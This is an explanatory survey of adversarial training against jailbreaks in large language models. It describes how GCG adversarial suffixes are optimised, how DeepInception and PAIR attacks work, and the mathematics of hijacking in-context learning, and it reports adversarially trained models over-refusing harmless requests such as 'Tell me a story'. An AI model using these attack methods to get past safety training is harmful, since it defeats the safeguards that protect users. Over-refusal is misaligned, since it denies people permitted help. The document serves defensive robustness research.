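# Why Adversarial Training Makes Large Language Models More Robust

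## What adversarial training is and what an explanation must account for

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs chosen to make it fail, so that it learns to behave correctly on them. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers in the 2010s. They now also apply it to large language models, mainly to protect chat models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to comply with a request it should refuse. The method lowers the success rate of jailbreaks, often including kinds that never appeared in training, but researchers disagree about why.

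### How an attack works

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to build a bomb, and the model refuses. The user sends the request again with twenty extra tokens (the words, word fragments and symbols that a language model reads and writes) at the end, and the reply begins "Sure, here is a guide". The added string is called an adversarial suffix. It often means nothing to people because a search program picked its tokens only to make that compliant opening likely.

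Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, write the search as an optimisation problem. Given a harmful request $x$ and a target answer $\hat y$, the attacker looks for the suffix $s$ of $m$ tokens that minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x \oplus s),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to an answer, and $\oplus$ joins two strings. The standard search method is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It starts from an arbitrary suffix, tries many token swaps, keeps a swap that makes the target answer more likely, and repeats. A longer suffix gives the attacker more tokens to choose and usually a stronger attack.

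### The training objective

Adversarial training puts a search like this inside the training loop. The usual formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is the correct output, and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, chosen from the set of allowed changes $S$. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss under these worst-case changes, called the robust risk.

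A robust risk near zero would rule out every attack in $S$, but it would not guarantee robustness to attacks outside $S$, which account for most of what needs explaining in language models. No one can compute the exact maximum for a large neural network, so training uses the worst input that a search procedure finds.

Chat models call for two adjustments. The attacker usually has a particular harmful answer in view, so the inner search makes that answer likely instead of just raising the loss. And a model that refused every prompt would satisfy a purely defensive objective perfectly, so the outer step also has to reward ordinary helpfulness. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built a loss with both adjustments. In the version that Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use, the outer problem is

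$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term, the "toward" loss, falls as the safe answer $y$ (say, "Sorry, I can't do that") becomes more likely in reply to the attacked request. The second, the "away" loss, falls as the harmful answer $\hat y$ becomes less likely. The last, the utility term, keeps the model answering normal requests. It is an average over a separate set $u$ of normal instructions with good answers and no attack. Some methods replace it with a penalty on any change from the original model's predictions on harmless text.

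R2D2, the method of Mazeika and colleagues, trains a model against a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with the harmful answer it targets. At each step, the training program draws eight prompts from the pool and improves each with five rounds of GCG against the current model. It then computes the toward and away losses on the improved prompts and the utility loss on a batch of ordinary conversations, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the sum of the three losses. The old attacks now work a little less well, so the next round of search faces a model that is harder to attack. Every 50 steps, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Training lasts 500 steps.

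### Three places to perturb

R2D2 changes the text of the prompt, as a real attacker would. But a model processes a prompt in several stages, and a training attack can act at any of them.

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a long vector of numbers, before its first layer. Continuous adversarial training leaves the text unchanged and adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to each token's embedding, with $\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon$. The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to one embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues set it between 0.05 and 0.1, relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) instead let the radius be infinite and limited the attack only by its number of search steps.

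Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations, the vectors that the model's hidden layers compute. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at once, and only at the positions of the prompt. They hypothesised that deeper layers represent more abstract features, and that training there might therefore better remove the mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour. The distinction between embedding and latent training is partly a matter of naming because, as *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) points out, the embeddings can be viewed as the network's first hidden state.

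Where the attacker intervenes has a large effect on how much computation an attack takes. Text is discrete, with nothing halfway between two tokens, so the attacker cannot improve a suffix by small steps along a gradient, the direction in which the harmful answer's probability rises fastest. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of length twenty. GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist promising token swaps, then has to run the model on the candidates to see which work. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to produce a single attack from scratch against a seven-billion-parameter model, which is why R2D2 keeps its pool from one training step to the next.

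Embeddings and activations are continuous, so an attacker who changes them can follow the gradient, and one calculation gives the direction for every token at once. For one training example, Xhonneux and colleagues counted 2,565 forward passes (running the model) and 5 backward passes (computing gradients) for R2D2, compared with 10 of each for their continuous method. Sheshadri and colleagues, who combined embedding and latent attacks, report a complete training run with over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2.

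### Measuring robustness and usefulness

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful output. For a harmful behaviour $b$ and attack prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i), b\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's reply and $c$ is a judge, normally another language model, that returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. A clear attempt counts even when the content is wrong, so malicious code that would not run is still a success for the attacker. This keeps a model's incompetence from passing for safety.

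These rates depend a good deal on how researchers measure them. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the maximum reply length could shift the rates in earlier work by up to 30%, and they fixed it at 512 tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues checked their judge by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it had marked as successful might be false positives. Hu and colleagues also report a stricter figure that counts a behaviour as broken if any of several attacks elicits it. Rates are therefore much safer to compare within one experiment than between papers.

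A model can become robust by becoming useless, so researchers also report utility. MMLU and ARC are multiple-choice exams, while MT-Bench scores replies in conversation. The AlpacaEval win rate is the share of answers that a judge model prefers to those of a fixed reference model, corrected for length. Researchers also measure how often the model complies with harmless requests, including some worded to resemble harmful ones.

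Exam scores alone can mislead. Testers usually run the exams without the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user, and Xhonneux and colleagues showed that a model can do well without it but refuse many requests in conversation. One model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began "Could you please". Robustness figures can also mislead without a utility figure beside them. Fu and Wang (2026) applied continuous adversarial training to the chat model Mistral-7B in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. The success rate of GCG fell from 74.6% to 7.4%, but the win rate also fell, from 91% to 16%. The win rates of the other five models in their experiment fell by less.

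### From images to chat models

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial training fast enough to be practical by computing each attack in a single gradient step. One of their networks for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of attacked images, and after adversarial training a network of the same kind misclassified 17.9%. Networks they trained instead on random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the attacked images. The improvement therefore came from choosing the worst change, since merely changing the input did very little.

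Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with many small ones, a procedure called projected gradient descent, and found that image classifiers trained against this one strong attack also resisted many others. They conjectured that a network that withstands this attack will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. However, all the attacks they tested made small changes to pixels within the same set $S$.

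Around 2020, researchers applied the method to language encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which turn text into representations for tasks like classification, often to improve performance on ordinary data. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) perturbed word embeddings while fine-tuning BERT and raised its score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) perturbed embeddings during pre-training and improved results on both standard and adversarial test sets. Improving both was surprising because making image models more robust often lowers their ordinary accuracy. Liu and colleagues guessed that changes to embeddings stay closer to realistic inputs than changes to pixels do, but they did not develop a theory.

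Adversarial training proved harder to apply to chat models. In 2023, Neel Jain and colleagues trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with no attacker adapting to the model, and reported negative results. R2D2, in February 2024, was the first method to improve robustness against a variety of attacks, and the embedding and latent methods followed within months. More recently, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues trained on text and embedding attacks together in *MixAT* (2025), and Hu and colleagues added prompts generated by a second language model.

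### The three facts

Any account of why this works has to explain three results.

Training on short attacks helps against longer ones. Fu and colleagues trained five chat models on GCG suffixes of a fixed length, between 5 and 50 tokens, and then attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training at 20 tokens cut the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting they tried. Using shorter suffixes also saves time, since training one of the models took 13.8 hours at length 20 and 20.4 hours at length 50. The protection against longer attacks is surprising, because a model that had only memorised its 20-token training suffixes should have no defence against suffixes six times as long.

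Training a model on perturbed embeddings makes it more robust to text attacks, even though a perturbed embedding generally corresponds to no token in the vocabulary and so could not be typed. On Vicuna-7B, another open chat model, Fu and Wang found that continuous adversarial training reduced GCG's success rate from 84.6% to 12.6%. Extra training on refusals is probably not the cause, because when Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Gemma, with the same kind of loss but no perturbations, its robustness did not improve. That control covers one model and one version of the loss, so it is only suggestive.

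Training on one attack partly helps against others. Mazeika and colleagues used their method, R2D2, to train a model only on GCG suffixes. GCG then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, the next most resistant model of that size. The R2D2 model also resisted every attack in the test better than a similar model trained without R2D2, but its advantage was smaller against the attacks least like GCG. Fu and colleagues found that the benefit can be uneven when they trained Vicuna-7B on suffixes and tested it against two attacks that use none. The success rate of DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, fell from 76% to zero once the training suffixes reached 20 tokens. The success rate of PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, fell from 84% to between 42% and 55%, and longer training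 suffixes brought no steady improvement.

Adversarial training can protect a model much better against some attacks than others. After Hu and colleagues gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model continuous adversarial training, GCG succeeded on 4% of harmful behaviours. Natural-sounding prompts, which a text generator had produced by working backwards from a harmful answer, succeeded on 88%. An explanation must account for both the protection and its limits.

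### Candidate explanations

There are six main candidate explanations, and several could be true together. Three draw on the theory of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Adversarial training may make the output less sensitive to any one part of the prompt, so that a hostile suffix has less effect. This is the natural reading of theorems that Fu and colleagues proved for linear transformers, which are simplified models that can be analyzed mathematically. Adversarial training may also make the model rely more on robust features, which are properties of the input that still predict the right answer after a small perturbation. Or it may teach the model a better procedure for learning from its prompt, one that a few corrupted examples cannot easily disrupt.

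The remaining candidate explanations come from work on chat models. Jailbreaks often succeed by weakening an internal signal that leads to refusal, and training may strengthen that signal. The defence in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) relies on this idea and removes refusal features during training. A more modest possibility is coverage, meaning that the model has learned to handle the kinds of attack it has seen and is protected against new attacks only to the extent that they resemble those. Finally, the model may have become more likely to refuse requests in general, which would lower the success rate of every attack but also turn away people with harmless requests.

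## How a transformer learns from its prompt, and why one altered example can mislead it

Three of the candidate explanations rest on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given the prompt "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a model can answer "maison" without being told to translate into French. The examples work as a small training set, so an attacker who controls part of the prompt can control part of the training data. To see what goes wrong, researchers mostly study a simpler task, linear regression, for which they can write down the model's whole computation.

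### Linear regression in a prompt

Each prompt has its own hidden weight vector $w$ with $d$ entries. The prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, followed by an unlabelled query $x_q$. The model must predict $w \cdot x_q$. Because $w$ is drawn at random for each training prompt, memorising one $w$ would not help, so the model has to learn a procedure for making the prediction from the pairs.

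The network in most of this theory is a one-layer linear transformer. It receives the prompt as a matrix with one column per example:

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & \cdots & x_N & x_q \\ y_1 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A single attention layer then computes

$$f(E) = E + W^{PV} E \cdot \frac{E^\top W^{KQ} E}{N}.$$

The matrix $W^{KQ}$ produces a score for every pair of columns, and $W^{PV}$ determines what information passes from one column to another. A standard transformer puts the scores through a softmax, a function that makes them positive and scales them to add up to one. The linear transformer uses the raw scores, which makes its training mathematically tractable. Its prediction is the number in the bottom right corner of the output, the same position as the query's missing label in the input.

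### What ordinary training produces

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reported an experiment in which a trained layer of this kind gave almost exactly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. Proofs followed within a year. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, showed that training from suitable starting weights reaches the best weights available to such a layer, and that the prediction is then

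$$\hat y = x_q^\top \, \Gamma^{-1} \Big( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i \Big), \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{N}\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I.$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how widely they spread in each direction, and $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of its diagonal entries. The formula assumes that prompts have the same length in training and in use. It multiplies each input by its label, averages the results, multiplies the average by the fixed matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$, and takes the product with the query.

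This is a gradient step in the following sense. Suppose someone wanted to fit a weight vector $v$ to the examples by minimising the squared error

$$\ell(v) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (v \cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

At $v = 0$, the direction of steepest descent is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. One gradient step from zero, with the matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ in place of an ordinary step size, gives exactly the vector that the transformer multiplies by the query. This is called a preconditioned step.

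Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, independently proved that these weights are optimal and explained the two parts of the matrix. With many examples, $\Gamma^{-1}$ is close to $\Lambda^{-1}$, which corrects for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. With few examples, the term with $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)/N$ matters, and it shrinks the prediction towards zero because a small sample is less reliable. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, showed that for standard Gaussian inputs a single gradient step remains optimal when the labels contain random noise, and even when they come from a nonlinear function.

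### A worked example

Suppose the inputs are two-dimensional, the prompt contains three examples, and the hidden vector is $w = (3, -3)$. If the training inputs have variance one in each direction and are uncorrelated, then $\Gamma = (1 + \tfrac{3}{3}) I = 2I$, so multiplying a vector by $\Gamma^{-1}$ halves it. The query is $x_q = (1, 0)$, whose true label is 3.

| Example | Input $x_i$ | Label $y_i$ | $y_i x_i$ | $x_i \cdot x_q$ |
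|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 3 | (6, 3) | 2 |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | −9 | (9, −18) | −1 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 6 | (6, −6) | 1 |

The average of the $y_i x_i$ is $(7, -7)$. Half of that, $(3.5, -3.5)$, is a fair estimate of $w$, and its dot product with the query is 3.5. The error comes from having only three examples and taking only one step. Zhang and colleagues proved that the error shrinks as the prompts get longer, both in training and in use.

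The last column of the table gives another way to read the same calculation. The prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac{2 y_1 - y_2 + y_3}{6},$$

a weighted sum of the labels in which each weight depends on how similar that example's input is to the query.

### Forcing any answer with one example

A hijacking attack alters examples in the prompt to force a chosen prediction on an unaltered query. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved that, for any prompt and any target value $y_{\text{bad}}$, an attacker can make the linear transformer predict exactly $y_{\text{bad}}$ by replacing any one example. The replacement can pair an ordinary random input with a specially chosen label, or any non-zero label with a specially chosen input. The theorem holds both during and after training.

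For an altered label the proof takes two lines. Write $W$ for the model's fixed matrix (after training, $\Gamma^{-1}$), and suppose the attacker replaces example $k$ with $(x_{\text{adv}}, y_{\text{adv}})$. The prediction becomes

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{N}\Big( y_{\text{adv}}\, x_{\text{adv}}^\top W x_q + \sum_{i \neq k} y_i\, x_i^\top W x_q \Big).$$

Everything here except $y_{\text{adv}}$ is a fixed number, so the prediction is a straight-line function of the false label. Setting it equal to $y_{\text{bad}}$ and solving gives

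$$y_{\text{adv}} = \frac{N y_{\text{bad}} - \sum_{i \neq k} y_i\, x_i^\top W x_q}{x_{\text{adv}}^\top W x_q}.$$

The only obstacle would be a zero denominator, which happens when the altered example has no influence on the query. For random Gaussian inputs, this has probability zero.

In the worked example, suppose the attacker wants the answer −10 and can change only the third label. The prediction is $(15 + y_3)/6$, which equals −10 when $y_3 = -75$. The attacker could instead keep the true label of 6 and get the same prediction by moving the third input from $(1, -1)$ to $(-12.5, 0)$.

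A false label of −75 stands out among labels of 3 and −9. Because each example counts for only $1/N$ of the average, an attacker generally needs a more extreme label in a longer prompt. Anwar and colleagues put no limit on the label's size, so the theorem describes a very powerful attacker. The attacker's goal is also stricter than that of most jailbreaks. Anwar and colleagues point out that a hijacking attack must produce one specific output, whereas a jailbreak may count as successful if it draws any unsafe reply from the model.

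### Why the model cannot protect itself

Anwar and colleagues trace the weakness to the model's learned procedure, which cannot identify and remove outliers. The formula applies the same rule to every example, without checking whether its label agrees with the others. A different matrix $W$ could only change how strongly the examples count, not add such a check. Ordinary training also does not reward the model for detecting outliers, since the training prompts contain none.

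Ordinary least squares, which finds the vector with the smallest squared error on the examples, has a similar weakness. On the clean prompt above, it recovers $w$ exactly and predicts 3. But its predictions are also linear in the labels. With the false label of −75 it predicts about −8.6, and with a label of −85 it would predict −10. Replacing one gradient step with a complete fit therefore does little to stop this attack.

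Least squares handles rescaled inputs better than the transformer because it computes its correction matrix from each prompt, while the transformer's is fixed in training. If someone doubles all three example inputs and labels them correctly, least squares still predicts 3, but the transformer's answer rises from 3.5 to 14 because both $x_i$ and $y_i$ have doubled. Zhang and colleagues identified this failure, which can happen without an attacker.

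An altered example can be identified only if there are enough unaltered ones to compare it with. The toy prompt has too few, because any two of its three examples fit some $w$ perfectly. Anwar and colleagues' experiments used 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs. If one of those 40 is altered, the other 39 still fit a single $w$, so the altered one stands out. Statistical methods such as least trimmed squares exploit this by fitting only the subset of examples most consistent with one another. Efficient methods that withstand a deliberate attacker are much harder to design, and most of the progress on them dates from the last decade or so.

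A theoretical result on Mamba, a type of language model designed as a faster alternative to the transformer, supports the diagnosis. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a one-layer version, in which a nonlinear gate follows linear attention, on classification prompts that contain outliers. The gate suppresses the outliers, and the model stays accurate at proportions of outliers that a linear transformer cannot tolerate. Standard transformers also have nonlinear parts, so the theorem does not automatically apply to them, but Anwar and colleagues found that GPT-2-style models were also easy to hijack until they were trained adversarially.

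### Misleading a model with true statements

The attacks so far rely on false examples. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues showed in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (2024) that true sentences can also mislead a model. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but it answers "Chicago" if the prompt begins with a statement that the tower is not in Chicago. Jiang and colleagues called this context hijacking. Repeating the true sentence made wrong answers more common in the models they tested, which included GPT-2, Gemma and Llama 2.

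Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) modelled this effect mathematically in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*. The label is now the sign of $w \cdot x$, either +1 or −1. The hidden vectors cluster around a common direction, so a trained model can often answer correctly without examples, just as GPT-2 can give the Eiffel Tower's location. To mislead the model, the attacker takes a copy of the query's input, moves it onto the boundary between the two classes, gives it the opposite of the query's correct label, and fills the prompt with $k$ copies of this example. A point just across the boundary would have that label, so the examples are correct in the limit, and they are as misleading as correct examples can be.

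Li and colleagues proved that a linear transformer with $L$ layers can carry out $L$ gradient steps, starting from whatever it has memorised. They then worked out the best such procedure for clean training prompts of $n$ examples, treating a well-trained transformer as one that has found it. The best step size is proportional to $1/(nL)$, so deeper models take more steps but smaller ones. Under further assumptions about the lengths of the prompts, the error on hijacked prompts is at most

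$$c_1 - c_2\Big(1 - \frac{kd}{nL}\Big)^{L},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants and the fraction leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The bound rises with the number of misleading copies and falls with depth and with the length of the training prompts.

Depth helps because a deeper model moves towards the misleading label in several smaller steps. After each step the model fits the misleading example a little better, so the next step is shorter, while a one-layer model makes the whole move in one step. If $kd/n$ is 0.5 and the omitted factors are ignored, a one-layer model moves 50% of the way from its memorised answer to the misleading label, a two-layer model 44% and an eight-layer model 40%. No number of layers brings the figure below 39%, so most of the benefit comes from the first few extra layers. When Li and colleagues trained linear transformers on this task, accuracy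 fell towards the 50% of random guessing as misleading examples accumulated, but it stayed higher in the deeper models.

They found the same trend in GPT-2. When asked for Rafael Nadal's best sport, the 12-layer version switched from tennis to basketball after two statements that Nadal is not good at basketball. The 24-layer version switched after eight and the 36-layer version after eleven. The deeper versions are also wider and have more parameters, so this is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Jiang and colleagues explain the effect by association instead. In their account, words in the prompt act as cues for retrieving facts, whatever the sentence means, so the model need not perform gradient descent on examples.

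Correct examples can still mislead recent chat models. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave models 32 labelled sentences and asked them to classify the sentiment of another. They reworded some examples to reverse their meaning, for instance changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and corrected the labels to match. Accuracy fell across several model families, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, sometimes below what the model achieved with no examples. Smaller models generally suffered more.

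The attackers in the two theories differ mainly in what they may write. In a one-step model, an example's influence is its label multiplied by its similarity to the query. Anwar and colleagues let the attacker choose a label of any size, so one example can make the model output any number. Li and colleagues allow only labels of +1 or −1 on inputs at the boundary, so their attacker has to repeat examples, and aims only to flip the answer's sign. Someone writing a jailbreak suffix is closer to the first attacker because they can use any text. The benefit of depth may not extend to that case, as Anwar and colleagues saw no consistent gain from adding layers to their GPT-2-style models.

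## Theory: why training on short attacks can protect against longer ones

Training on 20-token suffixes makes a chat model harder to jailbreak with 120-token ones. Fu and colleagues explain this using a one-layer linear transformer, for which they derive formulas for the parameters that a form of adversarial training produces. The formulas imply that a model trained on a few altered examples gives less weight to every example in its prompt. A longer attack therefore does less damage, because the attacker's extra examples also get less weight. The drawback is that the model gives less weight to the unaltered examples as well.

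### The suffix attack

The task is again linear regression. The inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Lambda$, and each prompt contains $N$ clean examples. The attacker inserts $M$ more examples between these and the query. The added examples start as ordinary, correctly labelled examples of the same task. The attacker then shifts each added input by a vector $\delta_i$ no longer than the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, but does not change the labels or the query.

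This attacker is much weaker than the one Anwar and colleagues studied, who could force any prediction by writing a large enough label. Fu and colleagues limit the size of each change because a real attacker has to pick tokens from a finite vocabulary. They assume that this limit, $\varepsilon$, grows like $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in an input. An input whose entries have variance one is itself about $\sqrt{d}$ long, so the attacker can still move it by roughly its own length.

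The small prompt from the previous section shows how the attack works. Its three examples had the hidden vector $w = (3, -3)$, and the query was $(1, 0)$ with true label 3. The model multiplied the average of the $y_i x_i$ by one half. If someone adds a fourth example with input $(1, 0)$ and label 3, the model predicts exactly 3. An attacker with radius 2 can move the new input to $(3, 0)$, which raises the prediction to 3.75.

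The robust risk against $M$ altered examples is

$$R(\theta, M) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat y - y_q\big)^2\Big],$$

where $y_q$ is the query's true label. Adversarial training tries to minimise $R(\theta, M_{\text{train}})$. The theory then has to say how large $R(\theta, M_{\text{test}})$ is for the trained model when $M_{\text{test}}$ is larger than $M_{\text{train}}$.

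### The surrogate loss

Fu and colleagues do not minimise this risk directly, because the model multiplies the prompt matrix by its own transpose, which mixes the attacker's shifts with the clean data and with one another. For arbitrary weights, this makes the worst shifts hard to find and the course of training hard to follow.

They therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a simpler function that is never below the true loss. To build it, they split the prediction into a clean part and three parts that contain the shifts. They separate the four with the inequality $(p+q)^2 \le 2(p^2 + q^2)$ and replace each part that contains shifts with an upper bound on its size. Fu and colleagues justify this in their conference slides by saying that minimising an upper bound also helps to reduce the true loss.

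Training starts from small weights in which certain blocks are zero. Fu and colleagues prove that these blocks stay zero, which removes two of the three attack parts. They model training as gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and show that the surrogate loss approaches its minimum exponentially fast. Their Theorem 1 gives the resulting model. On a prompt with $n$ examples it predicts

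$$\hat y = x_q^\top W \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i\Big), \qquad W = \big(\Gamma(M_{\text{train}})\,\Lambda + \varepsilon^2 \psi(M_{\text{train}})\, I\big)^{-1} \Lambda,$$

with

$$\Gamma(M) = \Lambda + \frac{\Lambda + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\, I}{N+M}, \qquad \psi(M) = \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\Big(\frac{M}{N+M}\Big)^2.$$

The adversarially trained model still takes one preconditioned gradient step, as the ordinary model does. Only the fixed matrix $W$ has changed.

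### How the attack term shrinks the weights

$\Gamma$ is the matrix from ordinary training with $N+M$ examples in place of $N$. It has the same role as before and does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

$\psi$ measures how strongly the suffix can influence the prediction. It equals $(M/(N+M))^2 \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$, where $M/(N+M)$ is the attacker's share of the prompt and $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the average squared label. The attacker can choose all $M$ shifts to push the prediction the same way, and the model divides their total by $N+M$, so their effect grows with the attacker's share. The share is squared because the loss squares the error. The labels matter because the model multiplies each input by its label, so a shift $\delta_i$ changes the sum by $y_i \delta_i$.

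If $M_{\text{train}}$ or $\varepsilon$ is zero, the term $\varepsilon^2\psi$ vanishes and $W$ is the matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ of ordinary training. Otherwise the term shrinks $W$ in the same way that ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalizes large weights, shrinks its fitted weights. Ridge regression adds a constant to the variance in every direction before inverting, which makes all the fitted weights smaller, most of all in low-variance directions.

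Suppose inputs have 20 entries, half with variance 1.5 and half with variance 0.5, and training uses 100 clean examples, 10 altered ones and $\varepsilon^2 = 20$. The trained model keeps about 44% of its ordinary weight in the high-variance directions and 10% in the low-variance ones.

Protection can carry over from short attacks to long ones because the model applies the same matrix $W$ to every example, regardless of the suffix's length. If training on ten altered examples makes $W$ smaller, each of a hundred altered examples will also count for less. In the small prompt, cutting the multiplier from one half to one eighth would reduce the effect of the attacker's shift from 0.75 to about 0.19. It would also reduce the prediction without an attack from 3, the correct answer, to 0.75.

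### Where the ratio comes from

Theorem 2 bounds the trained model's risk against a suffix of any other length:

$$R(\theta_*, M_{\text{test}}) \le 2\operatorname{tr}\Big[\Lambda^3 \big(\Gamma_{\text{test}}\Lambda + \varepsilon^2\psi_{\text{test}} I\big)\big(\Gamma_{\text{train}}\Lambda + \varepsilon^2\psi_{\text{train}} I\big)^{-2} + \Lambda\Big],$$

where $\theta_*$ stands for the trained weights and the subscripts show which suffix length goes into $\Gamma$ and $\psi$. The factor with the test subscripts grows with the strength of the attack, and the inverse square comes from the trained weights. The final $\Lambda$ is what remains when the weights are zero.

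To read off the dependence on length, Fu and colleagues assume that neither suffix is longer than the order of $N$, that $\varepsilon$ is of order $\sqrt{d}$, and that the variances in $\Lambda$ stay bounded. Corollary 1 then gives

$$R(\theta_*, M_{\text{test}}) \le O(d) + O\Big(\frac{d^2}{N}\Big) + O\Big(N^2\, \frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\Big).$$

The last fraction is the fourth power of $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, the ratio that Fu and colleagues later compare with attack success rates on chat models.

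The training penalty $\varepsilon^2\psi$ grows with $M_{\text{train}}^2$, so once it dominates, the weights shrink like $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$. The attack shifts the prediction in proportion to the weights times $M_{\text{test}}$, or $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}^2$. The loss squares this shift, which gives the exponents in $M_{\text{test}}^2/M_{\text{train}}^4$.

So if the attack becomes four times as long, doubling the length of the training suffix keeps the last term about the same. Fu and colleagues conclude that training on suffixes of length of order $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to defend against a suffix of length of order $M$.

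### A worked case

With $\Lambda = I$, every direction behaves alike and $W$ is just a number $a$ times the identity. The formulas simplify to

$$a = \frac{1}{\gamma + \varepsilon^2\psi}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{d+1}{N+M_{\text{train}}}, \qquad \psi = \frac{d\,M_{\text{train}}^2}{(N+M_{\text{train}})^2}.$$

Suppose $d = 20$, $N = 100$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 20$, and the model is tested against 100 altered examples. Without adversarial training, $\gamma$ is 1.21 and the multiplier $a$ is 0.83. With 10 altered examples in training, $\gamma$ is 1.19 and $\varepsilon^2\psi$ is 3.31, so $a$ falls to 0.22. With 20 altered examples in training, $\varepsilon^2\psi$ is 11.1 and $a$ is 0.08.

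The bound in Theorem 2 becomes $40\,(101.1\,a^2 + 1)$. The table compares it with two risks that also follow from the model's formula, one under attack and one on clean prompts of 100 examples. The last row shows the zero predictor, which ignores its prompt and always answers zero.

| Altered examples in training | Multiplier $a$ | Bound under attack | Actual risk under attack | Risk on clean prompts |
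|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 2,800 | 470 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 240 | 60 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 67 | 22 | 8.5 |
| Zero predictor | 0 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Training on 10 altered examples, the square root of 100, cuts the bound by more than a factor of ten. But the error on clean prompts rises from 17% to 62% of the zero predictor's error, and with 20 altered examples it reaches 85%.

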